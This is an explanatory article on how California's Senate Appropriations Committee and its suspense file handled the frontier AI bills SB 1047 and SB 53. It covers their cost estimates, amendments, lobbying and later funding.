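# The California Senate Appropriations Committee and the Frontier AI Bills SB 1047 and SB 53

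## How the committee and its suspense file work

The Senate Appropriations Committee is the fiscal committee of the California Senate, the upper house of the state legislature. Policy committees first decide whether a bill is a good idea. The Appropriations Committee then reviews the bill's cost to the state before the full Senate votes. The committee approved one bill in May 2024 and another in May 2025 by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, on "frontier" AI, meaning the largest and most capable models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, SB 1047, and signed the 2025 bill, SB 53. Both went through the committee's suspense file, where it holds bills above a cost threshold and decides them all at one hearing.

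The committee has seven members. The President pro Tempore, who leads the Senate, assigns them and picks the chair and vice chair, according to Ballotpedia's *Appropriations Committee, California State Senate*. Five Democrats and two Republicans sat on the committee for both bills. A list from the Office of Senator Mike McGuire (2024), then President pro Tempore, has Anna Caballero as chair and Brian Jones as vice chair, with Angelique Ashby, Josh Becker, Steven Bradford, Kelly Seyarto and Aisha Wahab as members. By the time of SB 53, only Caballero, Seyarto and Wahab remained, and Christopher Cabaldon, Megan Dahle, Tim Grayson and Laura Richardson had joined them, according to the office's *Senate Leader McGuire Announces Leadership Team, Committee Membership for 2025-26 Legislative Session*.

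Caballero and Wahab also sat on the Senate Judiciary Committee in both years, so they had a chance to consider the policy in Wiener's bills before reviewing the costs in Appropriations. Wiener chaired the Budget and Fiscal Review Committee, a separate body that works on the state's annual budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's staff consultants divide up the bills and write a committee analysis of each, which describes what the bill does and lists its estimated costs.

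### The two bills on arrival

SB 1047 reached the committee as a bill to regulate AI developers directly. It applied to "covered models", which included any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. Among other safety duties, developers of these models would have had to write a safety protocol and keep the ability to shut a model down. The Attorney General could have sued developers who broke the rules. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen developers, and the state would have planned CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for AI research.

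SB 53 was a much smaller bill when the committee received it, with no safety duties and no new regulator. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes two parts. The first protected whistleblowers at companies that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing power. These companies could not punish an employee for reporting a "critical risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that the company's model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, by means such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They also had to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The second part set up a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and then dissolve. This part would take effect only if the legislature funded it.

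### From referral to the suspense file

The Legislative Counsel, the legislature's own lawyers, marks a bill "fiscal" if it affects state money. Under the legislature's joint rules, a fiscal bill that passes its policy committees goes to the appropriations committee of that house, according to Capitol Weekly's *Considering fiscal measures and the suspense file process*. SB 53 had gone through the Governmental Organization and Judiciary committees by April 8, 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee meets on Mondays at 10 a.m., typically from early April to a fiscal deadline in May and from late June to another in August, according to the Office of Senator Anna M. Caballero's *Senator Anna M. Caballero Assumes Position as Chair of Appropriations Committee* (2024). Authors who want to amend a bill before a Monday hearing must submit the text by noon the previous Tuesday, so that the consultants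 have time to write the analysis.

The cost figures come largely from the agencies that would have to do the work. The Department of Finance, which answers to the governor, relays some of them at the hearing, often while opposing the bill. CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), the transcript of the August 5, 2024, hearing, includes many examples. On one bill, a Finance representative reported that the University of California expected ongoing costs of at least $1.6 million, and she opposed the bill partly for that reason. On several others, she had no file and nothing to report. At the start of the April 22, 2024, hearing, Caballero announced that the department had no file on any of the 42 bills (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations*, 2024).

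Rule 8 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for 2025-26 requires the committee to refer a bill to the suspense file if its fiscal impact in any single year would reach $50,000 from the General Fund (the state's main account) or from private funds, or $150,000 from special funds, which hold money set aside for particular purposes. News reports and guides, including *Frequently Asked Questions about Actions by Appropriations Committees* (Micheli, 2024), often shorten this to $50,000 for the Senate and $150,000 for the Assembly. This summarizes the difference between the houses fairly but omits the Senate's $150,000 threshold for special funds.

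"Fiscal impact" includes spending, lost revenue, and cost pressures, which are likely demands for future spending that a bill does not itself require. The committee does not subtract offsetting revenue, so a regulator funded entirely by fees would still count at its full cost. A pilot project counts at what it would cost statewide.

The cost threshold for the file is also low. For one bill in August 2024, the Department of Education wanted $304,000 for three new positions and their expenses, or roughly $100,000 each. At that rate, one new state employee is enough to send a bill to the file. SB 1047 was unlikely to avoid it because the bill included a whole new office.

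A bill can skip the committee's hearing and vote if the chair finds, under Senate Rule 28.8, that it has no significant fiscal impact and sends it straight to the Senate floor. In May 2026, a bill on sales tax and infant formula took that route while dozens of others went to the suspense file, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026).

For the rest, the first hearing is usually a formality. Authors may waive their presentation if they write to the chair by 5 p.m. on the Thursday before, and nearly all do. When SB 53 came up on April 21, 2025, the agenda had 63 measures. All but one were candidates for the suspense file, and every candidate's author had waived presentation. Caballero told the room that the hearing was "about the budget, not about the merits of the Bill", according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations*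 (2025). She called SB 53 and asked in turn for supporters, opponents, and questions from members. Nobody spoke, and the bill moved to suspense.

The committee had just argued about the one bill that was not eligible for the suspense file, Caballero's own bill to pay about $1.2 million in legal fees that the state owed after lawsuits. Rule 8 exempts such claims bills, so members had to vote on it immediately. Seyarto, the vice chair, objected at some length to taking the money from the General Fund.

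### The suspense hearing

The appropriations committees of both houses clear their suspense files twice a year, in May for bills still in the house where they began and in August for bills that have crossed over. On May 14, 2026, they acted on 978 bills in simultaneous hearings, according to *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 1,000 Bills* (RCRC, 2026), a report by an association of rural counties. *California Lawmakers Hold Hundreds of Bills in Suspense Amid Budget Deficit* (Gillmore, 2024) reports that the rules allowed no debate at the May 16, 2024, hearing, which released SB 1047, and that members had settled most votes beforehand.

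The committee can pass a bill out of the file unchanged, pass it with changes through a "do pass as amended" motion, or hold it. Holding a bill "effectively kills it for the year", according to *Which bills survived the Legislature’s first fiscal axe?* by Cal Cities, an association of California cities. Amendments are often meant to reduce a bill's cost. Committee staff draft them and record them in an addendum to the committee analysis, which is important for tracing a bill because the hearing itself may reveal little about what changed. An amended bill then goes to second reading on the Senate floor, where the Senate writes the committee amendments into the text before its final vote.

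### What the chair controls

The chair has one of seven votes, and a bill needs a majority. But the chair can decide when a bill is heard, limit the time for testimony, decide whether Rule 28.8 applies, and bring a bill up from the suspense file on two days' notice. Only the committee or the full Senate can move a bill off the file and on to second reading. The rules set no standard for choosing among the bills on the file and do not require the choice to be explained. Reporters tend to describe the results as the chairs' own decisions. This is probably close to the truth, since so much is settled before the hearing, though the rules do not give the chair that power.

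A small change to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* has given the chair more discretion. A bill that the chair finds to have no significant cost "will be sent" to the floor under the 2021-22 rules, but "may be sent" under the 2025-26 rules.

Anthony Portantino, a Democrat from the Los Angeles area, signed the 2021-22 rules as chair and still held the post in 2023. In February 2024 McGuire named Caballero, a Merced Democrat whom CalMatters (2024) called a close ally of his, as the next chair. She took over on March 11 and was chair when both of Wiener's bills came before the committee. On December 23, 2025, Monique Limón, who followed McGuire as President pro Tempore, appointed Sabrina Cervantes of Riverside as chair, effective February 1, 2026, according to *Senator Sabrina Cervantes Appointed Senate Appropriations Committee Chair* (Office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes,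 2025). The other six members kept their seats.

Cervantes is the most recent chair, but that may change. Limón made her appointments for the remainder of the 2025-26 session (Office of Senator Monique Limón, *Senate Leader Limón Announces Leadership and Committee Membership Appointments*), and the legislature is in recess until December 7, 2026 (Ehisen, 2026, *Capitol Briefs*).

### The dispute over secrecy

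Critics object mainly that legislators decide the fate of hundreds of bills out of public view, between the two hearings. CalMatters (2025) called the suspense hearing the legislature's "most secretive and fast-paced" and said chairs reject bills "with little explanation". After the Assembly's committee held a bill for state-guaranteed health care in May 2024, a supporter of the bill called the file "one of the most anti-democratic institutions" in California government, in a post that Gillmore quotes. The supporter complained that a committee meant to check costs had become a place to kill bills without anyone having to defend the decision.

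Outsiders can easily find committee decisions that they cannot explain. In May 2024 the Senate Appropriations Committee passed a bill by Senator Roger Niello to keep California on standard time all year. In May 2025 it held another Niello bill, with the subject "Permanent standard time". The committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2025) lists the second bill as "Held in Committee and under submission" and gives no reason. Perhaps money was tighter, or the second bill differed in an important way.

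The argument for the suspense file is that the committee should weigh bills' costs together, because a new program that looks affordable on its own may look much less so beside several hundred others competing for the same money. Caballero made this point on the day SB 53 went to suspense, saying the committee would look at the full budget as well as the bills. Micheli (2020), in *The ‘Suspense File’ Process Used in Considering Fiscal Legislation*, also gives this as the intent of the procedure, but warns that the practical implications "are another matter". Deficits made this argument more pressing in both years. "The budget had a huge impact on what we did," Caballero said after the May 2024 hearing, LAist reported. Cervantes, defending her first round of decisions in May 2026, said they followed "careful analysis and thoughtful consideration", according to CALÓ News.

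This seems a good argument for deciding the bills together, but a weaker one for giving no reasons. Cost is also not the only factor. In August 2024 Buffy Wicks, who chairs the Assembly Appropriations Committee, said her committee had prioritized several reparations bills even though some were expensive, according to CapRadio, a Sacramento public radio station. That same week, Caballero said her own committee had tried to favor less expensive bills and to amend others to cut their cost. "It's an inexact process," she added, "but that's what we were trying to do."

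Parts of the process are public, however. The committee must take public testimony before it refers a bill to suspense. At the April 2025 hearing, a line of witnesses supported a bill on foreign governments' intimidation of people in California, and one argued that it would save money on investigations, but nobody came to speak for SB 53. The current rules also let the public have the committee's analysis of a bill before or at the hearing, whereas under the 2021-22 rules only members and authors could see it before the hearing.

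### Dates for both bills

SB 1047 went from introduction to veto in just under eight months, and SB 53 took about a month longer to become law. Most of the dates below come from the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* for SB 1047, and from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) and the bill tracker Plural Policy for SB 53. Concurrence is the vote by which a bill's original house accepts the other house's amendments.

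| Stage | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | February 7, 2024 | January 7, 2025 |
| Referral to the Senate suspense file | Before May 16, 2024 | April 21, 2025 |
| Release by the Senate Appropriations Committee | May 16, 2024 | May 23, 2025 |
| Release by the Assembly Appropriations Committee | August 15, 2024 | August 29, 2025 |
| Senate concurrence | August 29, 2024 | September 13, 2025 |
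| Governor's decision | Veto, September 29, 2024 | Signature, September 29, 2025 |

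## What the two bills were expected to cost

When the bills came before the Senate Appropriations Committee, SB 1047 was expected to cost much more than SB 53. The Department of Technology, which would have housed SB 1047's Frontier Model Division, expected to spend more than $7 million to set up the division and start on CalCompute, and more than $9 million a year after that. When SB 53 reached the committee a year later, its only item with a cost estimate was planning CalCompute, at $2.5 million to $7.5 million, and the state would spend that money only if the legislature provided it. SB 53's safety duties were added later, in the Assembly, and the Department of Justice expected its share of the work to cost about $2 million a year.

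### The Department of Technology's estimate for SB 1047

The Senate committee's analysis of SB 1047, which CalMatters (2024) reproduces, lists the Department of Technology's costs first, and they are by far the largest. The department wanted 26 positions paid from the General Fund. Two were for temporary managers to design and set up the division, and 24 were for permanent staff to run the division and CalCompute. The department also wanted money for outside consultants in the short term, and a special recruitment strategy because demand for AI expertise was growing.

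The $9 million annual cost comes to $375,000 for each of the 24 positions, though it also covers consultants. That is nearly four times the roughly $100,000 a position that the Department of Education wanted for another bill that August. If the set-up costs and a full year of running costs had fallen in the same year, the first year would have cost about $16 million and the first five years about $52 million. Both totals are minimums, because the estimates were "over" $7 million for set-up and "over" $9 million a year for running costs.

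The analysis does not divide the total by task, so it is hard to judge whether 24 people was a reasonable number. This made no difference to whether the bill went to the suspense file, because the running costs alone were 180 times the committee's $50,000 threshold.

### Courts and jails

The cost to the courts depended on how many cases the bill produced, which the committee's staff did not try to predict. Staff put the cost of running a courtroom at about $8,300 per eight-hour day and wrote that the total would be significant if the cases took 50 or more hours of court time in all. At that rate, 50 hours cost $51,875, just over the committee's threshold.

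The bill would also have created criminal cases. A developer would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, either that a model qualified for an exemption from the safety rules or that the company was complying with them. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign the annual certification of compliance. Staff gave the example of four two-day perjury trials a year, which would take eight courtroom days and cost $66,400. Three such trials would have cost $49,800, just under the threshold. Both examples seem meant to illustrate how little court time makes a cost "significant" rather than to forecast the number of cases.

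Counties run the jails, so they would have paid to hold anyone convicted. Staff put the average cost at $29,000 per person per year, or $87,000 for a three-year sentence, but described the possible cost to counties as "in the hundreds of thousands of dollars" a year. Courts would have had to impose at least three such sentences every year for the cost to reach $200,000.

This seems very unlikely. The certifications applied only to models above the bill's computing threshold, and Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, noted that no such model publicly existed yet. Only a handful of executives could have committed the crime. The state also would not have had to repay counties for the jail costs, because new crimes are not reimbursable mandates. Staff still listed a cost pressure on the General Fund because the state has given counties extra money for overcrowded jails since 2011. The question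 no longer mattered once the perjury provision was removed from the bill in August 2024.

The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, expected SB 1047 to cost it almost nothing. The Frontier Model Division was to draft model jury instructions for cases under the bill, and the council thought it could review them with its existing staff and procedures.

### What the SB 1047 estimate left out

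The SB 1047 analysis lists costs for the courts that would hear the Attorney General's lawsuits but omits the lawyers who would bring them, probably a real cost. A year later, the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, wanted eight new staff for SB 53, a lighter law. The comparison is not exact, because the SB 53 estimate included reviewing incident reports, which SB 1047 assigned to the Frontier Model Division.

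The Department of Technology gave one combined estimate for the division and for work to "define, scope, and implement initial stages" of the CalCompute cluster. Nobody estimated what the state would pay to build the full cluster and keep it running, which could easily have been the largest cost in the bill. For scale, Encode Justice put the cost of developing a single model covered by SB 1047 at $100 million or more. The bill allowed the department to take private donations, grants and local funds for CalCompute, but the analysis does not estimate how much those would provide.

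The analysis also left out fee revenue, which made the bill look more expensive than it might have been. The division could have charged developers fees, including one for each certification, high enough to cover the reasonable costs of administration. The fees would have gone into a new fund within the General Fund, and the division could have spent them once the legislature appropriated them. Staff described the fees in their summary of the bill but did not estimate the revenue. If ten developers had split the full $9 million, for example, each would have paid $900,000, less than 1% of the cost of one covered model. The fees might not have covered CalCompute, in which case taxpayers would have paid some of the $9 million, but the net cost to the state could still have been far lower than the analysis suggests.

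Leaving out the fees was consistent with the committee's rule against subtracting offsetting revenue, but it makes the estimate less helpful to a senator who wants to know a bill's net cost to the state.

Staff also said that many of that year's AI bills "would require duplicative work" and could lead to inconsistent recommendations. This implies the legislature could have saved money by coordinating the bills, though staff did not say how much.

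### How the largest figures disappeared

On May 16, 2024, the committee adopted amendments that deleted several of the Frontier Model Division's responsibilities, and staff revised the cost estimates in an addendum. The addendum replaced the $7 million and $9 million figures and the number of positions with a statement that the department "indicates significant one-time costs and ongoing costs". It removed the worked examples from the entries for courts and jails but otherwise left those entries unchanged.

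The analysis that senators received before the floor vote repeated the addendum, so the only cost it gave in dollars was "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for county jails, which was probably the least realistic estimate. It did not mention that the department had asked for 24 permanent staff.

The original figures were for a division with more duties, and the department may not have had time to produce new ones, which could reasonably explain why staff wrote "significant" instead. But the amendments kept the division and CalCompute, so the old figures would still have been a better guide if staff had labeled them as out of date.

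### SB 53 in the Senate committee

The committee's first analysis of SB 53, reproduced by CalMatters (2025), lists only one cost. The Government Operations Agency, the parent agency of the Department of Technology, expected to spend $2.5 million to $7.5 million from the General Fund on the CalCompute consortium. The money would pay for a project team, outside experts and staff time for research and planning. The range is wide because the agency did not know how large a system the consortium would have to plan.

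The $7.5 million was for planning CalCompute. As with SB 1047, there was no estimate for the cluster itself, and SB 53 made the consortium responsible for working out what it would cost to build and maintain. Because the consortium depended on a later appropriation, the committee could pass SB 53 without committing the state to any of the $7.5 million, whereas SB 1047 would have created a new office outright.

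The first analysis has no entry for the whistleblower protections, which were the other half of the bill. On May 23, 2025, the committee adopted amendments that widened those protections, and staff added "unknown, potentially significant" costs to the courts. The amendments do not fully explain the addition, because the earlier version already allowed lawsuits over violations. Staff seem to have missed a cost the first time.

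The floor analysis of SB 53 retained the dollar figures, unlike the 2024 floor analysis of SB 1047, so senators voting in May 2025 could see both the agency's cost range and the warning about the courts.

### The Assembly committee's estimates for SB 53

By the time SB 53 reached the Assembly Appropriations Committee in August 2025, the Assembly had amended it to require large developers to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents to the Attorney General and, from 2030, hire independent auditors. The Senate committee never estimated the cost of these duties because the Senate had already passed the bill when they were added. The table compares the Senate committee's estimates with those in the Assembly committee's August 20 analysis.

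| Provision | Senate committee, first analysis | Senate committee, May 23, 2025 | Assembly committee, August 20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning CalCompute | $2.5 million to $7.5 million | $2.5 million to $7.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Running CalCompute | No entry | No entry | Unknown, potentially significant |
| Court cases | No entry | Unknown, potentially significant | Unknown, at about $1,000 per courtroom hour |
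| Whistleblower enforcement by the Labor Commissioner | No entry | No entry | Unknown, potentially significant |
| Incident reports and enforcement by the Department of Justice | Not in the bill | Not in the bill | $1.1 million in 2025-26, then $2 million a year |

For SB 53, the Department of Justice wanted eight staff, including attorneys, analysts and IT specialists, as well as outside consultants. The request works out at $250,000 a position, compared with $375,000 for SB 1047. The department told the Assembly committee that it could carry out the bill only if the legislature gave it more money. It might also have had to enforce the whistleblower protections, but Assembly staff found that the bill did not make clear who was responsible for doing so.

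The Government Operations Agency had settled on an estimate of $2.5 million for the consortium, the bottom of its earlier range. It expected to rely on contract workers because the consortium's report was due so soon. Assembly staff seem to have had some doubts about the figure. They noted that the agency could not break it down, and they gave a looser range, from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions. They added that the agency had left out the consortium members' expenses, which might be a few thousand dollars or a few tens of thousands.

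The two committees' cost estimates differ mostly because the committees reviewed different versions of SB 53. But the version the Senate committee reviewed included the whistleblower protections and the possibility of placing CalCompute at the University of California, and only the Assembly committee listed possible costs to the Labor Commissioner and the university. The Assembly committee's analysis was more complete on the parts of the bill that both committees saw, though it often listed costs as "unknown."

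The estimates were soon out of date. On September 5, 2025, the Assembly amended the bill so that developers would report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, instead of the Attorney General. The amendments also required the Department of Technology to review each year which models and developers the law should cover. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses repeated the August estimates without updating them in its analysis of the final bill for the Senate's concurrence vote on September 13. The analysis still listed incident reports as the Department of Justice's work and gave no cost for the two agencies with new duties.

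### What the governor's budget proposed for SB 53

The governor's proposed budget for 2026-27 included eight positions for the Department of Justice, at $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The department had estimated the previous August that it would need eight positions and $2 million a year, so the request was 10% higher in the first year and 5% higher after that. The proposal did not include the $1.1 million that the department had expected to need in 2025-26.

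The number of positions stayed the same even though the department no longer had to receive and review incident reports, which is a little surprising. That may have been a small part of the work. The Attorney General still has to enforce the law and publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports.

The Office of Emergency Services was to get $618,000 a year and two positions to set up the reporting system and receive developers' confidential risk assessments. Budget staff found that the proposals for newly enacted laws roughly matched the estimates made while the bills were moving through the Legislature, except for the office's SB 53 money. The administration said the earlier analysis had left out that cost because of the late amendments.

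The Department of Technology would get one permanent manager and a one-time $360,000 for temporary help and consultants, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for April 23. The department warned that it would otherwise miss the deadline for its first report on the law's definitions, which was January 1, 2027, only six months after the budget year began.

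Together the three requests come to about $3.2 million in 2026-27 and $2.7 million a year after that, plus the manager's pay. The continuing cost is about a third higher than the Department of Justice's estimate alone, almost entirely because of work that the September amendments moved or added. It is still less than a third of what the Department of Technology wanted each year for SB 1047. These were the governor's requests, not final appropriations. In March, staff recommended postponing a decision on the first two, and in April they recommended approving the third.

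### CalCompute without money

As of May 2026, nobody had appointed the 14 members of the CalCompute consortium, because the legislature had not appropriated the money that the law requires first, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the funding. The coalition was collecting applications from would-be members and doing its own research on the questions that the consortium is supposed to answer.

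The 2026-27 budget does not seem to have changed this. The Government Operations Agency's items in the subcommittee's May 28 agenda include an education grant program and a new civil rights office, but nothing for CalCompute. CalCompute is also missing from the agency's section of the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) and from the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Changes in University of California General Fund Spending* (2026), which lists the university's new money in the July budget plan. Technology spending in the $351.7 billion budget mostly continued existing projects, according to StateScoop's *Digital identity, IT modernization and procurement feature in California’s new budget* (2026).

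Cost alone is unlikely to be the reason. The consortium's $2.5 million would have been about $7 of every $1 million in the budget. The Assembly's report lists $4 million a year for the education grant program, which the Legislative Analyst's Office had recommended ending, and the university's table lists $5 million for stadium lighting at Berkeley. The state could afford projects of this size, so CalCompute was apparently not a high enough priority.

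The consortium's report is due on January 1, 2027, and the state now seems unlikely to produce it in time. But missing the date would not break the law, because this part of SB 53 takes effect only when the legislature funds it.

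## How the bills were amended, and who pressed for changes

The Senate Appropriations Committee made small changes to both bills, and the Assembly made the large ones. In May 2024 the Senate committee deleted three duties of SB 1047's Frontier Model Division. Three months later, the Assembly Appropriations Committee abolished the division. In May 2025 the Senate committee widened SB 53's whistleblower protections. Wiener added the bill's safety duties in July, after it had left the Senate, and the Assembly cut them back in August and September. Companies and trade groups had asked for many of the cuts, but there is rarely evidence that a particular request led to a particular amendment.

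### The Senate committee's changes to SB 1047

The committee's addendum of May 16, 2024, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), describes the change in one line. Under the heading "Author Amendments", it lists the deletion of "several provisions" on the division's responsibilities. Comparing the April 30 and May 16 texts shows that the division would no longer have had to:

- set up confidential forums where developers could share ways to manage risk without breaking antitrust law
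- advise the legislature on AI bills on request
- monitor AI safety risks and the markets for AI models

The amendments cut the division's listed duties from 14 to 11. None of the deleted duties had required anything of developers. The division could still review their certifications, issue safety guidance and charge them fees. The amendments also added a requirement that the division review its guidance on AI emergencies at least every two years.

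The addendum does not explain the deletions. Saving money seems the most likely reason, since staff had warned that the year's AI bills would duplicate one another, and several agencies could easily end up monitoring the same risks. Staff did not estimate how much the deletions would save.

The addendum credits the amendments to the author but also records that the committee adopted them. An author can propose or agree to a change, but it goes into a bill on the suspense file only if the committee votes to pass the bill as amended. The label therefore reveals little about whether Wiener volunteered the changes or accepted them to get his bill off the file. In July 2024, staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee used more precise labels for their own changes to SB 1047, separating "author's amendments" from "author/committee amendments".

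### The business groups' letter of May 8, 2024

Eight days before the Senate committee acted on SB 1047, the California Chamber of Commerce and nine other business groups wrote to the committee's members to oppose the bill. Although they were writing to a fiscal committee, they discussed the state's finances only in their closing paragraph. They warned that the bill would cost the state "tens of millions of dollars" during a difficult budget year, and argued that it would drive AI investment out of California and reduce future tax revenue.

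The first claim was consistent with the Department of Technology's estimate, at least over several years. The groups gave no figure for the lost tax revenue. Wiener told the Senate that CalCompute would instead help the industry grow by giving startups and researchers a part in developing large AI systems, but he gave no figure for that benefit.

The rest of the letter was about policy. The table compares its main objections with what later happened to the bill.

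| Objection in the letter | Later change to SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| It was unclear which models would count as performing like those above the computing threshold | On June 5 the Assembly deleted this category and limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train |
| Fines of up to 30% of a model's development cost were too harsh | On June 5 the Assembly kept the percentages but applied them only to the cost of computing power |
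| The Frontier Model Division's role was too broad and ambiguous | The Senate committee deleted three duties in May, and the Assembly committee abolished the division in August |
| Developers could face criminal charges | The Assembly committee removed the perjury provision in August |
| Cloud companies would have to vet customers and be able to shut down their computing | None |
| The federal government should set the rules | None |

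The groups got much of what they wanted, but this does not prove their letter was the cause. Other critics raised similar objections, and the groups had not specifically objected to any of the three duties that the Senate committee deleted. They were worried about the division's power to write safety tests and standards, which the committee left in place.

Wiener and the bill's sponsors answered the policy objections mainly by stressing how few models the bill would cover. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that the bill would force developers to prepare for imaginary dangers. Wiener replied that the past decade had shown what happens when a new technology grows without anyone assessing its risks.

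### Amendments in the Assembly's policy committees

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five more amended versions of SB 1047 after May 16, all from the Assembly. Two of them, from June and July, strengthened the bill in some ways.

The June 20 version moved the Frontier Model Division from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency and put it under a new five-member board. It also required the division to issue regulations every year, starting by January 2027, to update which models the law covered. These changes gave the division more power, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed it from the bill less than two months later.

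The July 3 version required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. It also protected employees who reported dangerous but legal conduct. To explain the whistleblower change, the Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff cited an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover only illegal activity. The change is one of the few amendments that legislative staff attributed to an outside request.

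Some groups wanted a tougher bill. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, offered to support the bill if it required independent review of developers' safety claims and let people harmed by serious incidents sue. The bill came to require independent audits but never gave victims a right to sue.

### The Assembly Appropriations Committee's rewrite of SB 1047

The Assembly Appropriations Committee released SB 1047 on August 15, 2024, with amendments that changed how nearly every part of the bill would work. The new text came out on August 19. Wiener's announcement and the text describe these changes:

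- **Perjury:** Civil penalties replaced criminal ones for lying to the state. Developers would send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, no longer signed under penalty of perjury.
- **The division:** The Frontier Model Division disappeared, along with its power to charge fees. The Government Operations Agency took over some of its work, including updating the definition of a covered model, and the board had to approve the agency's regulations.
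- **The legal standard:** Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, where earlier versions had required "reasonable assurance" that their safety protocols would work. Courts already use reasonable care in negligence cases, where it means the care that a reasonable person would have taken.
- **The Attorney General's powers:** The Attorney General could no longer seek civil penalties unless a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Earlier versions had put a similar limit on orders to shut down or delete a model, but not on fines.
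- **Modified models:** A company that adapted someone else's model had no duties under the bill unless it spent at least $10 million on the additional training.
- **CalCompute:** A consortium would plan the computing cluster. The bill had previously told the Department of Technology to have consultants create it.

The committee strengthened some requirements, moving the start of annual audits from 2028 to 2026 and giving the Attorney General access to the full audit reports on request. But the Senate's floor staff concluded that the Assembly's amendments would "drastically narrow the requirements imposed on developers". The final version, dated August 22, left the bill's official summary essentially unchanged.

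Abolishing the division and ending the perjury provision could save the state money. But the new standard of care and the $10 million threshold concerned how much to demand of companies and had little to do with the state budget. The Assembly committee was reviewing costs but also settling policy disputes, which it did much more than the Senate committee had in May.

### Anthropic's requests and Wiener's reply

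On July 23, 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote to Wicks, the Assembly committee's chair, offering to support SB 1047 if the legislature amended it. Anthropic wanted the bill to hold companies responsible mainly for catastrophes they caused, with much less enforcement beforehand. It also asked the legislature to abolish the Frontier Model Division, to make the quality of a company's safety plan a factor in judging whether it had taken reasonable care, and to drop the rules on vetting cloud customers.

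The committee removed the division from the bill and limited the Attorney General's power to act before any harm occurred. The amended bill also listed factors for judging reasonable care, including how a developer's safety plan compared with those of other companies. It kept the rules for cloud companies.

When Wiener announced the amendments, he said that they did not include everything Anthropic had requested but that he believed they addressed its core concerns and those of many others in the industry. This is direct evidence that Anthropic influenced the amendments, but it does not show that the company was responsible for every change, since the business groups had objected to the division and the perjury provision in May.

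Wiener defended the earlier bill while announcing the cuts. He said that opponents had misrepresented the perjury provision and that civil penalties would deter lying well enough. He also played down the loss of the division, saying that the Attorney General's office had always been responsible for enforcement. That was true of lawsuits, but the division would also have reviewed developers' certifications and advised the Attorney General on possible violations.

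### The Senate committee's changes to SB 53

The Senate committee's amendments to SB 53 on May 23, 2025, widened the whistleblower protections but did not add safety duties, create a regulator or reduce the bill's cost. The committee therefore left the main purpose of Wiener's bill unchanged in both years.

### The working group and the July expansion

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. In its final report, published on June 17, 2025, the group recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risks and others can check what they disclose. The group did not endorse any bill.

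Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he would expand SB 53 to put these ideas into law. The largest developers would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions to protect intellectual property, and report serious incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. The bill would also protect both employees and contractors who reported dangers. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he called the bill "a work in progress" and promised to refine it with all stakeholders.

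The working group influenced SB 53. Wiener named its report as his source, and the new duties closely followed its recommendations. But the Assembly later weakened several of these duties, as the table shows.

| Working group's recommendation | SB 53 after the July amendments | SB 53 after September 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should disclose their risks and how they reduce them | Large developers publish detailed safety protocols | Large developers publish a more general "frontier AI framework" |
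| Outsiders should evaluate safety | Annual independent audits from 2030 | No audits, but large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Developers must report incidents, and users may | Reports go to the Attorney General | Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblower laws should cover more than illegal acts | Employees and contractors can report catastrophic risks | Only employees who work on managing serious safety risks have protection |
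| The state should be able to update which models or developers the law covers | The Attorney General can change the definition by regulation | The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature |

### The sponsors' letter of August 7, 2025

The bill's sponsors, Secure AI Project, Encode AI and Economic Security California Action, wrote to Wicks on August 7 with 31 other signatories. Unlike the business groups in 2024, they began with the cost to the state. They argued that CalCompute would add no cost unless the legislature chose to fund it, which left incident reporting, possible new regulations by the Attorney General, and enforcement as the remaining costs. They added that penalties from a successful enforcement case would more than cover the cost of the bill.

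The point about CalCompute was right, but the one about penalties was weaker, because the Department of Justice would have to read reports and keep staff even if every company obeyed the law. It weakened further when the Assembly cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. With the department's costs estimated at $2 million a year, one maximum penalty would then cover six months of them instead of about five years.

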